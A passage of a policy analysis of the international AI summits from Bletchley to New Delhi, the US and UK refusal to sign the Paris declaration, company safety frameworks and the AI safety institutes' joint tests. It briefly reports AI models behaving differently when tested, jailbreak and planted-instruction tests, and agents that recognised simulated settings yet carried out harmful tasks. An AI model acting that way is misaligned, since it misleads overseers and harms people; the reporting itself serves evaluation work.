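The most specific step governments had agreed to take on frontier risk was to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave as examples a model that helps people acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or by copying itself without help. With a shared threshold, institutes in Japan and Britain could examine the same model and reach the same verdict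 on whether it was too dangerous to release without further protection.

In May 2024, ministers in Seoul agreed to identify such thresholds, with the "ambition" of having proposals for them ready before the French summit. This was not a firm promise, but it set a task that people could check. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, no account of progress and no new date. Officials may have exchanged ideas in private, but the summit adopted no proposals for thresholds.

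Companies did better, with sixteen agreeing in Seoul that before the Paris summit they would each publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and one, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese. More organisations joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded the additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

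CSIS found that many of the companies met the deadline, and by Mowshowitz's count all the major Western developers had published something. Among the newest frameworks he reviewed, Microsoft's applies to any model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or that the company expects for other reasons to be among the most capable. Microsoft tests these models throughout their training. Amazon set its critical level for automated research at an AI that could replace human researchers and develop frontier models by itself.

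xAI named the five tests it would use, but not the scores at which it would act. It also admitted that its plans for dealing with loss of control were unfinished, which Mowshowitz preferred to pretending otherwise. He thought that Microsoft and Amazon had made serious attempts to work out when a model would be too dangerous to release, though he saw nothing that would stop Microsoft's managers from going around their own rules. He found Meta's framework grudging.

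When the summit opened, several large developers had written their own thresholds, but governments had not agreed on any shared ones. This is probably partly because a company can write a framework alone, while a shared threshold needs many governments to agree. As a result, each company decides for itself what counts as too dangerous, which is what shared thresholds were meant to prevent. Both deadlines had passed before the United States and Britain refused to sign, so signing on the last afternoon could not have changed either result. They could have changed the result for thresholds by pressing for the work in the months before the summit, as could every other government that had promised it in Seoul.

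### What Washington reportedly asked for

Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats The Times's account that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the UN. Torchio and Tasin list the same three objections without naming a source, so they may have relied on the same article. After the refusal, The Times gave a narrower account, in which the Americans had pushed to remove language about inclusive and sustainable AI. The Financial Times quoted an official from a signatory country, who was present for the talks, as saying that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off.

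The reported objections about the environment and the UN therefore fit what other people were saying. The evidence for the objection about existential risk is thinner, because it depends much more on the original article. That objection is still plausible, since the US vice-president had told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety.

If the account is right, it seriously weakens the claim that the United States stayed away because the text was too weak. In that case, the Americans had what they wanted on frontier risk and still refused to sign, so their reasons must lie in the rest of the text. Even if The Times was wrong about existential risk, the remaining objections concern what was in the statement, not what was missing from it.

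Parmy Olson's column in the Taipei Times suggests what a strong text might have contained. Olson wanted companies to be required to test new systems before release and share the results. She also wanted a deadline for binding international laws and clearer capability thresholds that would trigger further audits. Each would have meant new obligations for American companies, on the day Vance warned other governments against "tightening the screws" on them.

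Britain's position is harder to judge. Kyle's promise of mandatory testing suggests that Olson's list would not have deterred the government. Yet somebody close to the British government told the Financial Times that the actual statement's wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the official complaint that it lacked clarity and left out hard questions. A text can be vague about some things and restrictive about others, but without knowing which words the British disliked, nobody can say whether they would have signed a stronger text.

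Worldcrunch argued that the United States objected more to a worldview than to the wording. It grouped the refusal to sign with the administration's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The argument is persuasive for the declaration's language on the UN but less so for frontier risk, because a government can dislike multilateral diplomacy and still want to know whether an AI model helps people make weapons.

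### Comparing the Bletchley and Paris lists

The UK government's Bletchley list has 29 names, including the EU, and 23 of them are also on the official Paris list that the Prime Minister of Canada published. The other six are the United States, Britain and the four that Wildeford noticed: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, also signed in Paris.

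The ministers' list from Seoul is a better comparison, because those ministers were the ones who agreed to work on thresholds. It has 27 countries and the EU, and the same six countries are missing from the Paris list. The table shows every Bletchley signatory absent from at least one of the two later lists.

| Bletchley signatory | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
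| Israel | Signed | Missing |
| Philippines | Signed | Missing |
| Saudi Arabia | Signed | Missing |
| Turkey | Signed | Missing |
| United Kingdom | Signed | Missing |
| United States | Signed | Missing |
| Brazil | Missing | Signed |
| China | Missing | Signed |
| Ireland | Missing | Signed |

Ireland's absence in Seoul means little, since the EU signed there. China's is more interesting, because China endorsed the Bletchley text, endorsed neither Seoul text, and then signed the Paris declaration, which had much less to do with frontier risk. It may have returned more because of the declaration's subject than because its view of dangerous models had changed.

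The comparison is also evidence against reading a Paris signature as a sign of commitment to the Bletchley agenda. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds, 21 signed the Paris statement, which did not mention thresholds. If anyone abandoned the Seoul undertaking in Paris, those 21 governments did so as much as the six that did not sign. France, as host, had more control over the text than any of the others.

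The number of missing signatures understates the loss, because the United States and Britain host most of the leading developers, and none of the sixteen companies that first made the Seoul commitments comes from the other four missing countries. This is the best argument for the view that the consensus ended, and it would be very strong if the declaration had been about the models those companies build.

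### Four ways the summit could have ended

If both countries had signed, news coverage would have been less dramatic and Macron would have had his success, but Vance would presumably have given the same speech. The symbolic view is right that nobody would have taken on a new duty on frontier risk. The United States would have reaffirmed a commitment to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and its scientific panel, and avoiding that was probably the most substantial thing it achieved by refusing to sign.

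The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes both countries, comes close to a test of whether their signatures would have preserved agreement on risk. In 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which covered testing for biological threats. All seven governments were still working together in 2025, but their statement on AI that year was almost entirely about the benefits, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Most of the content about risk had gone, perhaps partly to keep American support. The analysis put the Trump administration first among the causes of the wider change in Western policy.

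If Britain had signed and the United States had not, news coverage that day would have focused on American isolation. Britain would have joined Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan as a signatory, and nobody could have accused it of following Washington.

*AI summit in Paris*, a report by the German technology news site heise, cites accounts that the British government saw no point in a joint declaration unless the leading AI nation also supported it, and did not want to oppose the Americans. The prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that Britain was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's version of the Guardian story. That is hard to believe, because The Times had printed the American demands during the summit.

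Signing was clearly compatible with membership of the safety institute network at the time, since Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea all belonged to it with the United States and all signed. Britain, however, also had a closer testing partnership with the American institute to protect. In any case, signing would have kept Britain some goodwill in Paris but done little about frontier risk, because the declaration left out the dangers Britain said it cared about.

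By not signing, the two countries with the most expertise in testing frontier models appeared to be abandoning the summit series together. One never gave its reasons and the other barely explained them. This gave an excuse to any government that wanted to do less. But not signing may also have helped, because negotiators reuse old wording. If all the leading AI countries had endorsed the Paris statement, a later host could have cited it as the agreed position, with frontier risk left out. Instead, the last summit texts that both the United States and Britain had signed were the ones from Seoul, which included severe risks and thresholds. This helps only if somebody later wants to take up those texts again.

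The remaining possibility is that France could have rewritten the statement to suit Washington. Judging by the reported American objections, it would have had to drop the title, which contains "inclusive", "sustainable" and "the planet". It would also have had to cut the references to the UN's development goals, the General Assembly and UNESCO, the work on AI's energy use, the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, and probably the priority on coordinating international governance. Of the six paragraphs, only the one on safety makes no mention of the UN, the environment or inclusion. Even that paragraph has a line about information integrity that might have troubled Vance, who attacked rules against misinformation in his speech.

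France would have given up most of what it had organised the summit to promote in exchange for an American signature and perhaps a British one. Many of the other signatories would have lost their reasons for signing, and the text's coverage of frontier risk would not have changed. The Americans did join the New Delhi declaration a year later, but shortly before its release their chief delegate, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

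## Did the refusal change the summits that followed?

For a while after Paris, it was unclear whether there would be many more summits. Some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for the series to end. They wanted to work instead through the UN's scientific panel, its Global Digital Compact and the Global Partnership on AI, an older intergovernmental group. They complained that Paris had produced few tangible results, which would have been just as true if the United States and Britain had signed.

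The refusal did not end the summits, but it may still have changed what governments agreed at them. Four months after Paris, the Swiss Federal Council announced in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it wanted to host a summit in Geneva. By January 2026 it had secured the funding and finished preparing with India, the next host, according to its *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

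### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, counts 300,000 people admitted, compared with the 100 whom Britain had admitted to Bletchley Park.

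Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described India's AI Impact Summit as a trade fair as much as a diplomatic meeting. China was almost absent because the event fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years.

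Many people expected the closing declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday. India said it had waited to "maximise" the number of signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. The wait helped, and the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the text.

### How many endorsed it

Published counts of signatories range from 86 to 92, and nearly all were correct for the day and for what was being counted. On 21 February, Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, as the Deccan Chronicle reported in *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so some outlets wrote 86 and others 88. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries.

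Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the next three days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so it dates from partway through those three days. Global Government Forum counted 89 countries and the EU, leaving out IFAD. The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia and has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD.

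Fifty-eight states signed the Paris declaration. Of the six Bletchley countries that did not sign in Paris, all but Turkey endorsed the New Delhi text. All 27 EU members also endorsed it, despite what some of their officials had told CSIS a year earlier. Nigeria, a founder of the public interest platform launched in Paris, and the African Union Commission are not on the list of endorsers. But Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine are, and a text that all four governments can endorse is unlikely to require much of any of them.

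### Three declarations compared

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | The main subject, including cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits; a promise on information integrity | Absent, apart from a phrase on "potential security aspects" |
| Environment | Climate and biodiversity, as fields where AI could help | A main theme, with an observatory for AI's energy use | Energy efficiency and AI's demands on natural resources |
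| Inclusion | Support for inclusive AI and a narrower digital divide | A main theme, and part of the title | Affordable access for all countries, without the word "inclusive" |
| National sovereignty | Acceptance that national policies may differ | A reference to countries' own frameworks for open models | Respect for "national sovereignty" and national laws |
| United Nations | The Sustainable Development Goals | The Global Dialogue, the scientific panel and UNESCO | Absent |

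The summit declarations lost most of their language on frontier risk between Bletchley and Paris. All that remained in the Paris statement was praise for the two safety summits and a single use of the word "risks", so India had almost nothing left to remove. The New Delhi declaration contains neither, and it does not mention any earlier summit.

Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to addressing safety. The signatories recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but do not name a danger that these measures should prevent. Governments at Bletchley Park had been more definite about companies, giving developers of frontier systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing (extract in Fortune, 2023).

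The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, mostly to describe projects that the signatories only "take note of" or "recognize". A government could endorse the declaration and ignore all of these projects, which include a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI that others can copy, and a Trusted AI Commons of technical tools and benchmarks.

The Indian summit's declaration differs less from the Paris one on access and energy than its vocabulary suggests. India wanted poorer countries to have affordable computing and connectivity, which is much of what the Paris signatories meant by inclusion. The Indian declaration also acknowledges that AI uses a lot of energy and natural resources, but it has no equivalent of the Paris plan to track energy use, and it recommends efficiency partly because cheaper systems would spread faster.

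Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris the year before. The government had objected that the Paris declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and had too little on national security. The New Delhi text does not contain the word "governance" and has far less on security than the Bletchley declaration. If those objections had been Britain's real conditions for signing, it should have found this text harder to accept than the Paris one. The obvious difference is that the United States was also signing the New Delhi declaration.

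### Did India write the text for Washington?

A good deal of circumstantial evidence, but no direct evidence, suggests that India chose its wording to win the American signature. India's declaration avoids nearly everything that American officials reportedly disliked in Paris, and it uses milder words for the subjects it keeps, such as energy.

India had also signed the Paris statement, and The Wire reported that its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called at that summit for "governance and standards" to manage AI's risks. A year later, neither word appeared in the declaration his government wrote. India may have dropped them to satisfy the Americans, but it may equally have done so to satisfy some of the other 89 countries. China, Russia and Iran, for example, have long favoured the phrase respect for national sovereignty, and India hardly needs American pressure to support it.

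Describing the negotiations to NDTV in *We Democratised AI*, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said a major focus had been to "democratise" AI, by which India meant wider access to it. He may have been describing only the part that went well, so his account does not settle whether the refusal changed the summits that followed.

The draft dated 10 February in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) already has the references to sovereignty and all ten uses of "voluntary". India later corrected some spelling and grammar and filled in the names. On 13 February, three days before the summit opened, the Council sent its members the declaration the EU was going to endorse.

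India therefore spent the last weekend collecting names for a finished text. Any bargaining with Washington over the wording must have happened before 10 February. That draft is labelled "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, and comparing the two might answer the question. Until somebody publishes the earlier version, the match between the American objections and the Indian omissions is only suggestive.

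The EU and the United States both endorsed the declaration from the summit in India, although they disagree about global governance of AI. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the endorsement as part of a commitment to strengthening global AI governance. On the same day, the head of the American delegation told the summit that his government totally rejected it. Both could endorse the declaration because it contains nothing on global governance.

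### What the companies promised

India also obtained a set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, from AI companies. The companies included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to work on "multilingual and contextual evaluations", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, by testing their models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected, especially in poorer countries.

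Neither promise is about severe risk, despite the word "frontier" in the title. In Seoul, all five American companies had agreed to set thresholds for severe risk. Those commitments still stood, but nobody extended them, and Perrigo found no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk in the new promises.

The language tests might help with severe risk indirectly. A model that refuses to help with a weapon when asked in English may comply in a language its developer tested less, and wider testing could expose the gap. But the stated purpose was to make models more reliable and accessible for people who don't speak English. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the promise on those grounds in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, as the result of years of research and advocacy.

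Stuart Russell, who had been scathing about the Paris summit, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control more urgently than ever, and that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

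Some of this discussion took place on the main stage, where Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned of a global totalitarian regime if AI became too centralised. As in Paris, people talked about these risks at the summit but the documents did not mention them, so the documents are a poor guide to what people there were worried about.

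### What the Americans said and what they declined to back

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, led the US delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also lists under secretaries from the state and commerce departments in the delegation, which had come largely to sell American technology. In his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he offered financing and technical volunteers to developing countries that import American AI technology.

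Kratsios was glad that the summits had moved from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He said that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up an atmosphere of fear, and described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". He argued that attention to safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He added that countries did not need to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic". A day later, the US government endorsed a non-binding declaration.

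Brookings suggested that the US endorsement in New Delhi might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, likewise saw a global shift toward voluntary safety measures. But the Paris statement was also voluntary, as were the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, so a general acceptance of voluntary texts can't explain why the administration refused in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi. Something else about the New Delhi text or the occasion must have made the difference.

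The occasion probably mattered, because refusing India's declaration would have embarrassed a partner the administration was courting. That Friday, the United States and India released a bilateral declaration on AI, as Arab News noted in *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. It promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", as quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The same week, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips. Nolan describes this as a marked warming after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. In Paris, Vance had already offended his audience by attacking European laws in his speech, so refusing to sign did little further harm.

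The second International AI Safety Report, published two weeks earlier, was a better test of the American position on frontier risk. The governments at Bletchley Park had commissioned the series, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Unlike the Paris and New Delhi declarations, the report is about the dangers of the most capable models. It found that AI systems match or exceed experts on some tests relevant to biological weapons. It also found that models increasingly behave differently during tests, which makes the other findings harder to trust.

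The United States did not back the second International AI Safety Report, although the first edition had listed the US Department of Commerce among its backers. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to endorse the final one. The department did not explain the change, so it is unclear whether the officials objected to the findings or were withdrawing from international agreements in general.

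The report did not need American support, and the withdrawal did not change its findings. Still, unlike the Paris statement, the document that the United States refused to endorse this time was about frontier risk. Britain and China both backed the report, so refusing the Paris statement together in 2025 did not lead Britain and the United States to the same position on the science a year later.

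Bengio presented the report in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither the report nor its findings, even though most of the countries that nominated panel members also endorsed it. The governments that still supported the Bletchley programme did not insist on a sentence about the report.

### Plans for Geneva

The next summit will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is leading the preparations as the government's delegate. She is working with several federal departments, led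 by the department for environment, transport, energy and communications.

The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the Swiss government has said they will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. That is a sensible precaution after two summits that observers compared to trade fairs. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in preparatory events called Road to Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

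Safety is again among the stated priorities, but the wording is broad. "Safe use" might cover both a hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic tool and a developer that releases a model that could help with a cyberattack. Neither Swiss document mentions frontier models, thresholds or the safety institutes. The Federal Office of Communications says the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments, so governments that want frontier risk on the agenda can still ask for it.

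The Swiss plans have changed. In November 2025, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) listed human and fundamental rights as one focus of the summit, along with contributing to the debate on international governance and regulation. The priorities of August 2026 do not mention rights. Switzerland still calls the meeting a summit on AI governance, a description that a host mainly concerned with getting an American signature might have avoided after Kratsios's speech.

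### Why the agenda changed

The later summits may have had so little on frontier risk because of the refusal in Paris, the hosts' own priorities, or the change of government in the United States. These explanations overlap, but each accounts for different parts of what happened.

The hosts' priorities best explain how the summits treated frontier risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an agenda that broadened gradually from Bletchley through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi, beginning well before February 2025. South Korea and Britain added innovation and inclusion in Seoul while Joe Biden was still president, and France had dropped most of the safety agenda before the United States and Britain refused to sign. India co-chaired the Paris summit and wanted AI to serve development. Wildeford had predicted that India would follow the French approach by default, and it did.

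The change of government in Washington explains the Americans' actions better than the refusal does. It accounts for Kratsios's speech, the hostility to the UN's work and the decision not to back Bengio's report, which the previous administration had supported. All of this would probably have happened even if Vance had signed in Paris as a courtesy to Macron. A different administration might also have pressed India for a paragraph on biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Biden administration had twice signed statements with such language, though nobody can know whether India would have accepted it.

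This leaves a smaller role for the refusal itself. It showed later hosts that the United States would stay out of a declaration it disliked, even a harmless one. If the United States had signed in Paris, India could have reused the Paris statement's phrases about inclusive and sustainable AI or the UN's Global Dialogue, and American negotiators would have found it awkward to reject wording their government had accepted a year before. The refusal may therefore have kept some language on those subjects out of the New Delhi declaration. It can't have kept out much on frontier risk, because the Paris statement had almost no such language to reuse.

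Ó hÉigeartaigh's forecast from early 2025 was fairly accurate, since the broad agenda in India did produce watered-down results. But he had expected a narrow agenda to win American support more easily, and India won that support with a very broad agenda after removing almost everything specific from it. Neither France nor India proposed a narrow agenda, so it remained untested at the summits.

Other governments could have pressed for it, but they had little to bargain with. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a small share in China, so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with the rest. That was already true when both signed at Bletchley Park. Both governments chose to take part then, and signing the Paris statement would not have obliged either to do so again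 in New Delhi.

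## Did the refusal weaken the network of AI safety institutes?

All ten members of the institute network still belonged to it in July 2026, but they were doing less together and on a narrower subject. They had published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and none since. The United States had helped lead the first test, played a small part in the second and did not take part in the third. The refusal in Paris explains little of this. Britain also refused to sign, yet it became more active in the network, and the American changes fit a policy that the Trump administration was applying at home anyway.

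### The network before Paris

Leaders had agreed in Seoul to set up the network, and its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which served as the first chair. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Officials hoped to address pressing problems in AI safety and to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. The Biden administration was therefore already presenting the network partly as a way to help American companies.

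In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members planned to research the risks of advanced AI, develop common practices for testing it, find shared ways to interpret the results and help other countries take part. They qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could withhold a test result without violating the statement. The network also had no power over companies, so testing before release still depended on voluntary arrangements with developers.

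The members also agreed to build a shared scientific basis for risk assessment, meaning a common way to judge how dangerous a model is. This was their most ambitious plan for frontier risk, but they had only listed six qualities that an assessment should have, such as being transparent and reproducible, and these would suit an assessment of almost anything.

The most sensitive testing stayed outside the network from the start. At the same meeting, the United States announced its own taskforce of the defence and energy departments, the National Security Agency and other agencies to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. Officials presumably did not want to share that work with the network's nine other members.

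In the first joint test, a modest pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on academic knowledge, on its tendency to make things up when summarising a text, and on its abilities in several languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls AI testing, identifies the American institute as the one that ran the language part, in which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot's main lesson was that small differences in how two institutes set up the same test could change the result, which is a good reason to agree on methods before comparing results.

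### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, but Kyle said its existing work "won't change".

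Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee with a fuller explanation. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also cited the warning about loss of control in Yoshua Bengio's safety report, so the institute's remit still included that danger, even though its new name suggests a focus on criminals and hostile states.

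The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was less reassured and saw the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. That goes further than the announcement, in which ministers described a partnership to assess risks. But a body that works closely with a defence ministry may well publish less.

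Britain's refusal to sign probably didn't cause it to rename its AI safety institute three days later, because a government can't easily plan a new team with the Home Office, a new remit and a speech in Munich in that time. Both decisions fit a policy that ministers had probably settled earlier. Britain's spokesperson had complained in Paris that the statement neglected national security, and the government then added "security" to the institute's name.

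On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. TIME reported that his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had told the San Francisco meeting that advancing as fast as possible without thinking of the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do".

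CAISI kept a good deal of its predecessor's work. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess Chinese and other rival systems, and to protect American companies abroad from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". That last task changed what the United States wanted from an international network. It gave CAISI a reason to attend meetings, if only to keep other members from writing something American companies would dislike.

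Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) described a deeper shift in national priorities. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Both views were partly right, since the tests for weapons and cyberattacks survived while the reasons for dealing with other governments changed.

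According to CSIS, people at the Paris summit already expected the American institute to change its name, so the idea did not arise from the refusal. In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a domestic group founded under Biden, although no declaration was at stake and no foreign government had to agree. The National (2026) reported that NIST wanted the consortium to help carry out President Trump's AI action plan and to cover innovation and adoption.

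Only Britain and the United States, the two governments that refused to sign in Paris, took "safety" out of their institutes' names. Canada, Singapore and South Korea kept it, and Australia had its own AI Safety Institute by July 2026. This is the best evidence from the names that the members were split, but it shows a split over how to present the work. After the renaming, the British and American institutes were both still supposed to test whether models could help with chemical weapons.

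### Who did the testing

The second joint test was larger than the pilot. The members had planned it for the run-up to the Paris summit, and Adan and colleagues date it to February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the main part, which Singapore led. The members translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, and gave them to two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.

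The tests were meant to show whether a model's safeguards still work when the language changes. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. A third model judged every answer, and people who spoke the language then checked its judgments.

Safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, usually within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Both models were worst at resisting jailbreaks. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. The automated judge was unreliable in places, and its verdicts differed from those of the human reviewers in nearly 19 per cent of the Japanese cases. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

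The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, systems that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a file the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, or an ordinary job carried a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

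The stronger agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23 per cent. The best scores in the previous test, which used ordinary conversation, were close to 99 per cent. The scoring exaggerates the fall, because an agent could fail an ordinary task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools, neither of which harms anyone. A few agents also identified their surroundings as simulated and carried out a harmful task while advising against doing such things in real life. The automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, and they were usually too lenient.

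These results are useful to anyone who tests models, but few of them concern severe harm. Apart from the cybersecurity work, the members tested for fraud, leaked passwords and help with ordinary crime. None of the three tests covered biological weapons, and the organisers had never promised that they would. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, described the main aim of the third test as "improving testing methods, not ranking models". The pilot, held under Biden, had the same aim.

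The American role in the tests shrank quickly. According to Adan and colleagues, the United States helped lead the pilot, commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second test, and was absent from the third. They relied on the published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Even so, the drop from running a third of the pilot to not taking part is too large for uneven reporting to explain.

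Most of the second test must have taken place before 11 February 2025, since the members had planned it to lead into the summit. The American role had therefore already shrunk when Vance spoke in Paris. The decline may have begun in the last weeks of the Biden administration, so the change of government might not explain all of it. The third test took place while Lutnick was reorganising the institute. The reorganisation is a simpler explanation for the American absence than the unsigned declaration, particularly as Britain, which had not signed either, ran the cybersecurity work in both tests.

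The network's record after July 2025 is more worrying. Adan and colleagues looked for further joint tests up to October 2026 and found none. Some members continued in smaller groups. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea followed up the third test with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), in which agents handled private information during 12 routine office jobs, such as preparing for a new employee's first day. But work by two institutes is not a substitute for work by nine or ten. American absence alone can't explain the lack of further joint tests, because the other nine had managed the third test without the United States.

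### San Diego, and a British coordinator

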